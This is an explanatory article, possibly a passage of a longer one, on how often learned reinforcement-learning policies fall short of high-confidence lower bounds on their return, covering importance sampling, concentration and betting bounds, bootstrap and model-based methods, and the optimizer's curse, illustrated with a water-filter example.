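# How often learned policies fall short of their high-confidence lower bounds

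## What does it mean for a policy to disappoint its lower bound?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program repeatedly observes a situation, takes an action and collects a reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In offline reinforcement learning, the analyst cannot try out a new policy before adopting it, and has only a record of what happened under an older one. The analyst must use that record both to choose a new policy and to estimate how much reward it will earn. Since the estimate may be wrong, a careful analyst also reports a high-confidence lower bound, a number that the policy's true reward should reach except with some small probability. A policy disappoints its lower bound when it earns less than that number, which happens now and then. How often this happens, how fast it becomes rarer as the record grows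 and what one gives up for the extra safety are statistical questions, and a very small example is enough to pose them.

### The setting

A water plant has one filter, which each morning is in one of two states, clean or clogged. The operator has two actions, running the filter or replacing it. Running a clean filter earns a reward of 1 for the day, and running a clogged one earns 0.8. Replacing the filter earns 0 for the day, but the filter is clean the next morning. A clean filter that runs all day is clogged the next morning with probability p. The true p is 0.2, but nobody at the plant knows this.

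The plant recorded its data while following a behaviour policy that always runs a clean filter and replaces a clogged one with probability 1/10. The manager is considering an evaluation policy, never used before, that replaces a clogged filter immediately.

To compare the two policies, the manager needs a single number for each. One convention is the discounted return. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph on the sample sizes such methods need, defines it as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward on day t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and a clean filter on the first day, the evaluation policy has a discounted return of about 8.5. The other convention is the long-run average reward per day, which Li, Kuhn and Sutter use throughout *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This average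 does not depend on the starting state. Under the evaluation policy, a clean filter lasts 1/p days on average and earns 1 each day, and then replacing it takes one day, which earns nothing. The policy's true value, V, is therefore an average of 1/(1 + p) per day, or 0.833 when p is 0.2. The behaviour policy averages 0.813.

The manager could find V by running the new policy for a few years. But Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) explain in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that this is often unacceptable, because a bad policy can be expensive or dangerous to run. Their examples include patient diagnosis and the automatic dosing of an anaesthetic. The manager therefore has to estimate V from the old record. Simply averaging the recorded rewards estimates 0.813, the value of the policy that produced the record, rather than V. Two thirds of the recorded days began with a clogged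 filter, compared with one sixth under the new policy, a mismatch known as distribution shift.

The record helps because a clean filter clogs at the same rate under any policy. The analyst can find the share of times a clean filter clogged, p̂, and compute the plug-in estimate 1/(1 + p̂), which treats observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. This works only because the old policy sometimes replaced a clogged filter. Otherwise, the record would contain no information about what replacement achieves.

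### The definition

Let D stand for the dataset and L for a lower bound computed from it. For a policy fixed before anyone looks at the data, V is a constant and L varies with D. Disappointment is the event that V is strictly below L, and the disappointment probability is

P( V < L(D) ).

The term comes from *From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017), which defines "out-of-sample disappointment" as the probability that the actual expected cost exceeds the predicted one. Li and colleagues define it in terms of rewards.

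A learned policy needs a second definition, because the data now determine the policy as well. Writing π̂(D) for the policy that the analyst picks after seeing D, the probability becomes

P( V(π̂(D)) < L(π̂(D), D) ),

and both sides of the inequality move. Suppose the plant's analyst also considers never replacing the filter, which earns 0.8 a day in the long run, and picks whichever policy has the higher plug-in estimate. Immediate replacement wins when p̂ is below 0.25. With 100 recorded clean days that happens in about 87% of possible datasets, and the learned policy is then truly worth 0.833. In the other 13% bad luck makes clogging look more frequent than it is, and the learned policy is worth 0.8. "The value of the learned policy" is thus a random quantity, and a guarantee proved for one fixed policy does not automatically carry over to it. Picking the highest estimate also tends to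 pick an overestimate, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

In an intermediate case, the bound L is fixed and only the policy's value V varies. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, the user chooses L and a failure probability δ in advance, and the algorithm returns a policy whose value falls below L with probability at most δ.

In every version, the probability is taken over datasets. If the plant collected its records from scratch many times under the same behaviour policy, each log would give a different L, and the probability is the share of logs for which L exceeds V. A confidence interval works the same way. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes the random procedure from the interval it has produced, which is "observed and fixed".

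With 100 recorded clean days, the rule "plug-in estimate minus 0.05" disappoints in 4.7% of datasets. If the log shows 12 cloggings, the rule gives a bound of 0.843, which fails because it is above the policy's true value of 0.833. If the log shows 20, the rule gives 0.783 and the bound holds. Neither bound has a 4.7% chance of being wrong, but an analyst who doesn't know p can't tell whether the bound from their log holds. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* points out that calculating a probability for a particular log requires a further assumption, a prior distribution over the unknown quantities.

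The disappointment probability also depends on the true value of p. If p were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the same rule with the same 100 clean days would fail in 1.8% of datasets. Since nobody knows p, a guarantee is useful only if it holds for every value p might take. Both Van Parys et al. and Li et al. therefore require their conditions to hold for every model they allow.

### Why the plug-in estimate fails half the time

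Collecting more data does not remove the need for caution. The plug-in estimate converges to V, so its error shrinks, but the policy disappoints whenever the estimate exceeds V, however small the error.

Van Parys and colleagues illustrate this with a plain average of T independent observations. By the central limit theorem, √T times the difference between the average and the truth approaches a normal distribution centred on zero. Multiplying by √T does not change the sign of the difference, so the probability that the average lies on the wrong side of the truth tends to one half. When the noise is normal, the probability is exactly one half at any sample size. An example in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* uses this fact for an average that falls below its true mean, and by symmetry the average falls above it just as often.

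The filter behaves the same way. The estimate 1/(1 + p̂) is too high exactly when p̂ is too low, which happens in 46% of datasets with 100 clean days and 49.6% of datasets with 10,000. The typical error falls from about 0.028 to 0.003, but the failure rate rises slightly because exact estimates, which do not count as failures, become rarer.

Bias is not the culprit. Li and colleagues note that the return depends on the transition probabilities in a non-linear way, so that unbiased estimates of the probabilities still give a biased estimate of the return. In the filter example this bias is real but tiny, about 0.001 at 100 clean days, and correcting it would leave the failure rate near one half. The only way out of the coin toss is to aim low on purpose. (An estimate with no noise in it escapes: the plug-in value of never replacing the filter is 0.8 in every dataset.)

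A lower bound can be so low that it is useless. Rewards at the plant are never negative, so the bound L = 0 cannot fail, but it gives the manager no information. Li and colleagues note that their own condition on disappointment is very weak for this reason, since subtracting a large enough constant satisfies it. Standard methods can also produce useless bounds. Thomas and colleagues applied a textbook inequality to 100,000 recorded episodes of a simulated driving task whose return lies between 0 and 1, and got a valid 95% lower bound of −5,831,000. A failure rate therefore means little unless one also knows the bound's conservatism, which is how far it sits below the plug-in estimate.

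### Level, probability and rate

The table gives the disappointment probability of three rules for the immediate-replacement policy when p = 0.2. The second rule subtracts an amount that shrinks as n, the number of recorded clean days, grows. Its factor of 0.457 comes from the normal approximation, under which the rule should fail 5% of the time. This calculation uses the true spread of the error, which a real analyst would have to estimate.

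| Clean days recorded (n) | Plug-in estimate | Plug-in minus 0.457/√n | Plug-in minus 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 42% | 9.8% | 23% |
| 100 | 46% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 400 | 48% | 5.7% | 0.02% |

The 5% behind the second rule is a nominal level, the failure probability a bound is designed to have. The entries in that column are actual disappointment probabilities. At 25 clean days, the actual probability is almost twice the nominal one because the normal approximation is poor for so few observations. The two can also differ for reasons that more data can't fix. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that a stated 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. If filters clogged in bunches, say during algal blooms, a formula that treats the days as independent would misjudge the error no matter how many days were logged.

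Li and colleagues note that work on data-driven optimisation sometimes uses "out-of-sample disappointment" for the significance level β, which is a design target. They define disappointment as the actual probability that a policy falls short of its lower bound, which is the meaning that matters for a deployed policy.

The decay rate describes a whole column of the table. A bound has decay rate r if its disappointment probability shrinks roughly like exp(−rT) as the amount of data T grows. More exactly, Van Parys and colleagues require that (1/T) · log P(V < L) end up at or below −r as T goes to infinity. The second rule has a decay rate of zero because its disappointment probability stays around 5% however large T gets. Extra data moves its bound closer to the plug-in estimate instead, so the zero rate is not a defect. The third rule's bound stays the same distance from the plug-in estimate,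 and its disappointment probability falls as T grows. By a standard calculation, its decay rate is about 0.016 per clean day.

The rate alone does not determine the disappointment probability at a given T. At 100 clean days, exp(−0.016 × 100) is about 0.20, but the third rule disappoints 4.7% of the time. The definition of the rate ignores any factor that changes more slowly than exponentially, and such a factor can put the true probability well above or below exp(−rT). Van Parys and colleagues therefore treat separately the stronger requirement that a known function g(T) cap the disappointment probability at every T. An analyst can use g(T) to calculate how many observations bring that probability below a chosen β.

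None of these numbers measures how badly a bound fails. For the third rule at 100 clean days, nearly half of all disappointments come from logs with exactly 13 cloggings, where L exceeds V by less than 0.002. A log with 5 cloggings would put L too high by 0.069, but it also counts as one disappointment. Some authors use "disappointment" for the size of the gap. In the 2006 paper that named the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler compute an "expected disappointment" of 0.85 for someone who picks the highest of three noisy estimates when all three options are truly worth zero. That figure, from a passage reproduced in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, is an average shortfall in units of the estimates' standard deviation, not a probability.

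A lower bound on V also doesn't guarantee the return of any single episode, because V is an expected value and episodes vary around it, sometimes very widely. Thomas and colleagues tested their method on a simulator of an advertising website, built from real data, in which each episode gives 20 chances to show a visitor an advertisement and each click earns 1. The new policy's true value was about 0.086 clicks per episode. From two million episodes recorded under the old policy, they obtained a 95% lower bound of 0.077, so the bound held. But a mean of 0.086 clicks implies that at least 91% of episodes have no clicks and earn 0, which is below the bound.

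## How is a lower bound on a policy's return computed from recorded data?

Most methods work in two steps. The analyst turns each recorded episode into an estimate of what the evaluation policy would earn, then averages these estimates and subtracts a margin for error. Other methods begin by fitting a model of the environment and derive the bound from the model, and some combine the two approaches. According to the survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), nearly all of this work assumes that the analyst knows the evaluation policy in advance. (Choosing it from the same data raises the failure rate.)

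### Reweighting the record

Importance sampling gives extra weight to the episodes that the evaluation policy would produce more often than the behaviour policy did. Take a recorded episode of H steps with states s₁, …, s_H, actions a₁, …, a_H and return R. Write π_e(a|s) for the probability that the evaluation policy takes action a in state s, and π_b(a|s) for the same probability under the behaviour policy. The weighted return is

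X = R × [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_e(a_H|s_H) / π_b(a_H|s_H)].

The product of ratios, called the episode's weight, compares how likely the whole episode is under each policy. The probabilities of moving from one state to the next are the same under both policies and cancel, so the analyst needs to know only how the behaviour policy chose its actions. If that policy has some chance of taking every action the evaluation policy might take, the expected value of X is V. If it never takes some of those actions, the expected value of X is at most V, provided that returns are not negative. Thomas and colleagues prove this and conclude that their lower bound is still valid when such actions are missing from the data.

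For example, suppose the water plant runs separate three-day trials under its old policy, each starting with a clean filter, and records the average reward per day. When the filter is clean in the morning, both policies run it, so the ratio is 1. When it is clogged, the new policy always replaces it, while the old policy does so with probability 1/10. The ratio is therefore 10 if the operator replaced the filter and 0 if the operator ran it.

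| What happened in the trial | Share of trials | Return | Weight | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter clean on all three mornings | 64% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter clogged once and replaced at once | 3.6% | 0.667 | 10 | 6.67 |
| Clogged filter left running for a day or more | 32.4% | varies | 0 | 0 |

The expected weighted return is 0.64 × 1 + 0.036 × 6.67 = 0.88, which is the new policy's true value over three days, but more than a quarter of it comes from 3.6% of the trials. The expected unweighted return is 0.95, because leaving a clogged filter in place increases the return over such a short period.

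Longer episodes make this much worse, because the ratios multiply. The weight always averages 1, but its standard deviation is 1.8 for three-day trials, 438 for twenty-day trials and about 10,000 for thirty-day trials. Over twenty days, only 2.5% of trials have a nonzero weight, and the largest possible weight is ten billion. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues) lists this exponential growth of the variance among the limitations of its method, and adds that it may be unavoidable when the future depends on more than the current state.

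The weight can be huge even when the policies do not differ much. A ratio of 2.9 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of more than a billion. In the 20-step simulated driving task of Thomas and colleagues, the largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest among 100,000 recorded episodes was about 316, and the average was 0.191. A good bound has to allow for huge values that do not appear in the data, without assuming that they are common.

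### Bounds that hold at every sample size

Let X̄ be the average of n weighted returns, s their standard deviation and δ the nominal level. The oldest of the standard bounds, Hoeffding's inequality, also needs b, the largest value that a weighted return could take:

L = X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

If the episodes are independent and every X lies between 0 and b, this L exceeds V with probability at most δ for any n. The formula doesn't use the spread of the data, so it must allow for the worst distribution between 0 and b. A b in the billions therefore makes L too low to be useful.

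The empirical Bernstein inequality makes the same assumptions but measures the spread. In the version by Maurer and Pontil that Thomas and colleagues use, it reads

L = X̄ − s √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) ).

Here b is divided by roughly n instead of √n, so its effect shrinks faster as n grows. But with b above a billion, even 100,000 episodes are far too few.

Thomas and colleagues eliminate b by lowering every weighted return above a threshold c to c. They then apply the empirical Bernstein formula to the truncated values, using c in place of b. Truncation cannot raise the mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on V. Lowering c narrows the margin but discards more of the reward. The proof requires a threshold that does not depend on the data used in the bound, so they choose c using one twentieth of the episodes and compute L from the rest. In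 the driving task, the best threshold was around 100.

Anderson's inequality gives a lower bound by moving a share √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ) of the probability from the largest observed values to zero and taking the mean of the resulting distribution. The bound therefore depends on the largest observed value rather than the largest possible one. The inequality requires all episodes to come from the same behaviour policy. Chandak and colleagues build a similar bound for weighted returns from several behaviour policies, and in their simulations it came close to the truncated bound for the mean.

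On the driving task, these methods gave very different lower bounds at a nominal level of 5%. For an average of 0.191, truncation gave a lower bound of 0.154, Anderson's inequality gave 0.055, and empirical Bernstein gave −129,703. Hoeffding's bound was in the negative millions.

More recent work builds bounds from betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that V is larger than some candidate value m. After each episode the capital is multiplied by

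1 + λ(X − m),

where the stake λ lies between 0 and 1/m, so that the capital never becomes negative. If V equals m, the bets are fair and the expected capital stays at 1. Ville's inequality then says that the capital ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. For δ = 5% the analyst rules out every m against which the gambler has reached a capital of 20, and L is the smallest m that remains. L is too high only if the gambler became that rich by betting against the true value.

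The formula contains no upper limit on X. The gambler may also adjust the stake to the spread seen in earlier episodes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which applies the method to experiments on the inner workings of neural networks, explains that the largest weight then doesn't multiply the whole margin, whereas in Hoeffding's formula it does. When the weighted values vary little, the betting bound can be much tighter than Hoeffding's.

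Betting bounds also let the analyst recompute L after every episode and stop as soon as it is high enough, because Ville's inequality holds for all sample sizes at once. With the older formulas, stopping at a favourable moment would push the failure rate above δ. Statisticians call a bound with this property anytime-valid, and a series of such intervals a confidence sequence. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses confidence sequences for policy values to search for the best policy as data arrive. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) derives upper and lower betting bounds on a fixed policy's value, which both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Both papers deal with contextual bandits, in which every episode has a single step. The argument also works for longer episodes, since the weighted return of a whole episode still has mean V and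 is never negative, but the weights are far more extreme.

Every bound described so far relies on known action probabilities. *How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?* (2025) points out that off-policy confidence sequences therefore cannot be applied to observational studies, where the exact probability of receiving each treatment is unknown.

### Bounds that hold only in the limit

Student's t bound uses the familiar formula

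L = X̄ − t · s / √n,

where t comes from a table and is about 1.65 for large n and δ = 5%. Its failure probability is exactly δ if the weighted returns follow a normal distribution. Weighted returns never do, but their average becomes approximately normal as n grows, so the failure probability approaches δ in the limit.

The bootstrap uses the recorded data, rather than a normal curve, to approximate how the estimate varies. The analyst draws n episodes at random from the record, with replacement, and computes the estimate from them. The analyst repeats this, say, 2,000 times and uses the 5th percentile of the estimates as the lower bound. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap is a refined version that adjusts for skewed data. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) call such bounds "semi-safe" because the bounds rely on the record being representative, which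 a small record may not be.

The table shows the results of applying all these methods to the plant's trials at a nominal level of 5%. Both logs contain the three kinds of trial in exactly their expected proportions, so the average weighted return equals V, which is 0.88.

| Method | Failure at most 5% | 250 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | at every n | 0.364 | 0.798 |
| Empirical Bernstein | at every n | 0.441 | 0.841 |
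| Truncated weights | at every n | 0.561 | 0.841 |
| Anderson | at every n | 0.590 | 0.789 |
| Betting | at all n at once | 0.724 | 0.851 |
| Student's t | in the limit | 0.753 | 0.860 |
| Bootstrap | in the limit | 0.76 | 0.860 |

The truncated bound uses a threshold of 1 for the small log. The best threshold for the large log is the largest possible value, 6.67, which makes the bound identical to empirical Bernstein. The betting bound uses a fixed stake of 0.2 for the small log and 0.02 for the large one. These stakes suit these logs well, but with 250 trials any stake between 0.1 and 0.3 gives a bound of at least 0.70.

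With 250 trials, Hoeffding's margin is four times as wide as the t bound's. Its guarantee allows a 5% failure rate, but its actual rate is below one in 100,000, so the bound is far more cautious than the plant needs. The betting bound has a guarantee at least as strong and is only 0.03 lower than the t bound. In an example this mild, most of the caution in the older inequalities comes from their looseness and isn't needed for a guarantee.

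How badly the t bound and the bootstrap can fail depends on which outcomes carry the large weights. In the plant's trials, the heavily weighted episodes have a positive return and pull the average up. A log with few of these episodes gives an estimate that is too low, so the lower bound stays below the true return. With 50 trials, the t bound fails in only about 1% of logs.

Now suppose the plant scores the same trials as losses by subtracting 1 from each day's reward. A day with a clean filter scores 0, a day of replacement scores −1, and the new policy's true value becomes −0.12. The heavily weighted episodes now lower the average, so a log without them overestimates the policy's value. Among logs with 50 trials, 16% contain no such episode. Every weighted return in those logs is 0, so the measured spread is also 0, and both the t bound and the bootstrap give a lower bound of 0, which is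 above the true value. Both therefore fail 16% of the time instead of 5%. The t bound still fails in 11% of logs with 250 trials and in 5.7% of logs with 2,500.

Heavy-tailed weights push a lower bound's failure rate above its nominal level because the rare episodes that would reveal both the low value and the large spread are missing from the record. No formula that relies on the observed spread can correct for their absence. Hanna and colleagues saw this problem in preliminary experiments, where bootstrap bounds on unscaled returns were overconfident. They therefore rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, which biases the weighted estimate downward.

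### Bounds from a fitted model

Importance sampling gives almost a third of the plant's trials weight 0, wasting the information they contain about how often a clean filter clogs. A model-based method uses every trial. The 250 trials contain about 450 clean days for which the plant also recorded the next morning. The plug-in estimate from these days, minus a margin based on the normal approximation, gives a lower bound of 0.863. The t bound on weighted returns is lower than that even with 10,000 trials.

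For larger problems, the bootstrap can supply the margin. Hanna and colleagues resample the recorded episodes, fit a model to each resample, simulate the evaluation policy in each model and take the 5th percentile of the simulated values. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, instead fit one model to the whole record and use it to generate many artificial records of the same size under the behaviour policy. They recompute the plug-in estimate from each artificial record, and the scatter of these estimates around the original one shows how far the original is likely to lie from the truth. This method needs only transitions from one state to the next, so it also works on records made up of episode fragments. Its coverage approaches the nominal level as the record grows, provided that the behaviour policy reaches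 every state and action that the evaluation policy uses.

Hanna and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can be wrong. First, the data may not include some action in some state, so the analyst has to assume what happens. In their driving task, the model then keeps the car where it is, which makes the estimate pessimistic and the bound safe. The second problem is more serious. If no model of the chosen type fits the environment, for instance because the analyst fits curves of the wrong shape, the estimate converges to a wrong value. The bootstrap cannot detect this, because every resample leads to the same kind of wrong model. If the estimate is too high, more data push the failure rate towards 100%, because the margin between the estimate and the bound shrinks while the error remains.

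Hanna and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of this error. It is at most

2√2 · H · r_max · √D,

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. D is the relative entropy between the true distribution of episodes under the evaluation policy and the model's distribution, and measures how improbable the true frequencies would be if the model were right. An analyst could subtract this quantity from the bound and be safe again, but it is usually much too large. Suppose the plant's model has a clogging rate of 0.22 instead of 0.20. The model then misjudges the three-day value by 0.011 per day, while the formula allows for an error of 0.13. They do not recommend subtracting it, and use it only to recognise situations in which a model is likely to mislead.

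Doubly robust methods take most of the estimate from a model and use importance-weighted returns from the recorded data to correct the model's errors. In the variant that Hanna and colleagues bootstrap, any bias from a wrong model vanishes as the number of episodes grows. With few episodes, this variant pulls the estimate towards the behaviour policy's value, because it divides the weights by their sum (with a single episode, the weights cancel and only the behaviour policy's return is left). If the behaviour policy is better than the new one, this pull makes the lower bound too high. Hanna and colleagues consider this harmless when the only question is whether the new policy beats the behaviour policy, since the bound will still lie below the behaviour policy's value.

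Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, apply the same idea to synthetic data. One of their methods trains a generative model on half of the record and averages the returns of episodes that the model simulates under the evaluation policy. It then takes the real episodes in the other half, subtracts simulated returns with the same starting state from their weighted returns, and adds the average difference to the estimate to remove the model's bias. The halves then swap roles, and the final estimate is the average of the two results. The interval is this estimate plus or minus a normal quantile times its standard error, so its coverage reaches the nominal level only in the limit of large samples. In practice, they cap the largest weights at about √n, and their theory does not account for the resulting bias.

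### Measured failure rates

Wang and colleagues provide the most informative recent figures. They tested bootstrap intervals on two simulated tasks with known true values. One is a ten-step problem with two states. The other, cliff-walking, is a grid where each move earns a reward of −1, a fall off the cliff earns −50, and moves often go in a random direction. They generated 100 records of each size and counted how many of the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value. The table shows the share that missed it when the behaviour and evaluation policies differed.

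| Recorded episodes | Cliff-walking, model-based bootstrap | Cliff-walking, episode bootstrap | Two states, model-based bootstrap | Two states, episode bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28% | 7% | 11% | 9% |
| 100 | 14% | 1% | 7% | 8% |
| 200 | 12% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| 500 | 5% | 7% | 8% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Over 100 repetitions, a method with a true failure rate of 5% will typically fail 1% to 9% of the time, so most of the entries are compatible with the nominal level. The model-based bootstrap on cliff-walking is clearly incompatible with it at up to 200 episodes. At 50 episodes, its intervals had an average width of 687, more than the total penalty for ten falls, yet they missed the true value more than a quarter of the time. Intervals can be very wide on average and still miss often if a few records produce enormous intervals and the others produce narrow ones that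 exclude the true value.

These intervals are two-sided, so a one-sided bound made from the lower end of a 95% interval should fail only 2.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues do not report how many misses had the true value below the lower end. Many probably did in cliff-walking, because the rewards are negative and a small record with few falls makes a policy look better than it is, as in the plant's trials scored as losses.

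In *PERRY*, Mandyam and colleagues compared 95% intervals on tasks that included a simulated running robot and hospital records of patients who received potassium. For the robot, with a true value of 1,976, their method gave an interval from 1,821 to 2,103. A competing importance-sampling method that also used synthetic data gave 970 to 1,122. On the hospital records, with a true value of 0.746, the competing method gave 0.711 to 0.719. Both of its intervals were entirely below the true value, so their lower ends would have been valid lower bounds. An ordinary doubly robust interval for the robot contained the true value but ran from about −10³² to 4 × 10³¹, because importance weights can make intervals extremely wide over episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

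On the hospital records, *PERRY*'s own method gave an interval of 0.29 to 1.48. The interval contained the true value but was as wide as one from importance sampling without synthetic data. These tables show only one interval per method, and one interval that contains the true value is weak evidence that 95% of such intervals would.

Policies that keep learning after deployment are harder to evaluate, even if the analyst fixes the learning rule in advance. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) finds that existing off-policy intervals for such policies often contain the true value much less frequently than they should. The paper's method fits a simulator to the recorded data, runs the learning rule in it and widens the interval to allow for errors in the simulator. Its guarantee also holds only in the limit.

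Older experiments by Hanna and colleagues did count one-sided failures. They computed 95% lower bounds, using 2,000 resamples for each, on 400 simulated records of every size for a version of the driving task and on 100 for a navigation task with cliffs. Failure rates were near or below the allowed 5% for all methods, but could exceed it when a record contained only two episodes. On the driving task, the model-based and doubly robust bounds failed much less than 5% of the time and were no looser than the others. On the navigation task, the researchers deliberately gave one model-based method the wrong type of curve. The method happened to underestimate the return, so its bound was loose but safe. They describe the opposite error, where a wrong model overestimates the return and makes the bound too high, as more dangerous.

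Bounds with a guarantee at every sample size have no comparable record of failures, partly because they fail so rarely. In their advertising simulation, Thomas and colleagues averaged ten trials to draw the curve for each bound, far too few to measure a failure rate of 5%. The simulation does show how much data these bounds need. With two million episodes, the truncated bound was 0.077, only just above the old policy's value of about 0.0765 clicks per episode. With five million it reached 0.0803, still less than halfway from the old policy's value to the new one's. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with the largest records they tried.

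## Why does choosing the policy on the same data raise the failure rate?

A 5% lower bound fails in at most 5% of datasets if the analyst fixed the policy before looking at the data. But analysts usually compare several policies on the same data and keep the one that looks best. The same random errors then affect both which policy they choose and how good it seems, so a bound that would be valid for any one of the policies can fail most of the time for the chosen one.

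### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated even if every single estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. The estimate of w is at least as high as that of b, and the true value of w is at most as high as that of b. Therefore

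(estimate of w − value of w) ≥ (estimate of b − value of b).

The choice of b does not depend on the data, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever noise can change which option wins.

If all options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by an average of 0.56 standard deviations when there are two options and 1.54 when there are ten. Differences between the true values shrink the overestimate, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler's original paper suggested, because an error in its simulation made the overestimates too small. For three options with true values spaced one standard deviation apart, their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54 instead of 0.22. At a spacing of two standard deviations,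 it gives 0.21 instead of 0.05, although the analyst then picks the best option 92% of the time.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation of its value, which pulls surprisingly high estimates down. This removes the average overestimate if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get the prior. The guarantee also holds on average over the prior, whereas a high-confidence lower bound should have a small failure rate whatever the truth is.

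### From overestimates to failed bounds

Suppose K policies all have the same true value V. The analyst computes a lower bound for each, every bound fails with probability 5% independently of the others, and the analyst reports the highest. That bound is too high if any of the K bounds is too high. All of them hold with probability 0.95^K, so the reported bound fails with probability

1 − 0.95^K.

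If each policy's bound fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 40% for ten policies and 99.4% for a hundred. Choosing the policy with the highest bound raises the failure rate because that bound is the most likely to be too high.

The failure rate is lower when one policy is clearly better than the others. If one of ten policies is better than the other nine by two standard errors of its estimate, the highest bound fails about 25% of the time. With a lead of four standard errors, the rate is 6.5%. Selection therefore raises the failure rate most when the candidates are about equally good, as successive versions of the same learned policy may well be.

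The failure rate also depends on whether the estimates share errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low. The higher estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they are identical. Policies evaluated on the same record usually share some of their errors, so the failure rate with ten candidates may be below 40%. It can also be higher, reaching 50% if no two of the ten bounds ever fail in the same dataset.

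### Testing on data that the learner has not seen

The simplest remedy is to split the data, choose a policy using one part, and compute its bound from the other. The policy is then fixed with respect to the held-out data, so an ordinary single-policy bound fails at its nominal rate, however aggressively the analyst searched for a high-scoring policy.

The policy improvement algorithm of Thomas and colleagues puts one fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set. It uses the training set to pick a single candidate policy and the test set to compute a lower bound on that candidate's value. If the bound reaches the level the user demanded, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found". Thomas and colleagues point out that if the algorithm instead tested just two policies on all the data and returned either one that passed, its error rate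 could be as high as 2δ.

Since each candidate policy gets only one test, the algorithm looks for a candidate that is likely to pass. It uses the training set to predict the lower bound on a test set of the planned size. Among policies with a high enough predicted bound, it picks the one with the highest estimated value. With few episodes, this search tends to find policies that look excellent in training and then fail the test. These failures waste data but are not dangerous. To make them rarer, the algorithm can mix the candidate with the original policy, choosing the proportions by cross-validation within the training set.

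In Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill, the version with truncated weights never changed the policy when it had 50 episodes. It found improvements with 900 episodes, or with 400 when it used cross-validation.

The protection disappears if the analyst uses the test set repeatedly. An analyst who keeps training new candidates and testing them on the same data until one passes is in effect choosing the policy on the test set. Using the test results to design the next candidate makes the problem worse. For example, suppose a website has 100 equally common kinds of visitor and two advertisements that work equally well on every kind. The analyst starts by showing everyone the first advertisement. For each kind of visitor in turn, the analyst checks on the test set whether switching to the second advertisement raises the estimate, and keeps every switch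 that does.

After 100 tests, the policy shows each kind of visitor whichever advertisement had the luckier data. With independent normal errors of equal size, the estimate for each kind is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high. Averaging over 100 kinds largely cancels the random errors of a fixed policy, but it doesn't cancel these overestimates, so the final estimate is about 5.6 standard errors too high. A 5% bound subtracts only 1.64 standard errors, so it fails almost every time. The best of 100 unrelated policies would be overestimated by only 2.5 standard errors. The overestimate is larger here because the 100 tests together choose among 2^100 possible policies.

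Thomas and colleagues face a milder form of this problem in *Daedalus*, an algorithm that repeatedly improves a policy and uses it to collect more data. The basic version discards its test data whenever it accepts a new policy. A variant called *Daedalus2* keeps them, which enlarges the test set and tightens the bounds. But the old test results determined which policy collected the new training data, and the next candidate depends on those training data, so it is no longer independent of the test set. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this but recommend the variant because they expect the effect to be small.

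In their experiments, *Daedalus2* never accepted a policy worse than the starting one in a small grid task or a simulation of online advertising. In Mountain Car, it accepted a worse policy less than 0.6% of the time, although the allowed rate was 5%. Loose bounds can't fully explain these low rates, because the version with bootstrap bounds did as well as the others, even though these bounds had failed about 5% of the time when Thomas and colleagues tried them on a skewed distribution. Most candidates were probably much better than the starting policy, so even a flawed test had few chances to accept a bad one. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of reusing test data when improvements are small or rare.

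Fresh test data don't solve everything either. *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) describes a procedure that requests new episodes in every round. It adds some to the training set, improves the policy, and uses the rest once to compute a bootstrap lower bound. It stops when this bound exceeds the value of the policy that produced the data. The procedure is meant to keep the chance of deploying a worse policy at about δ.

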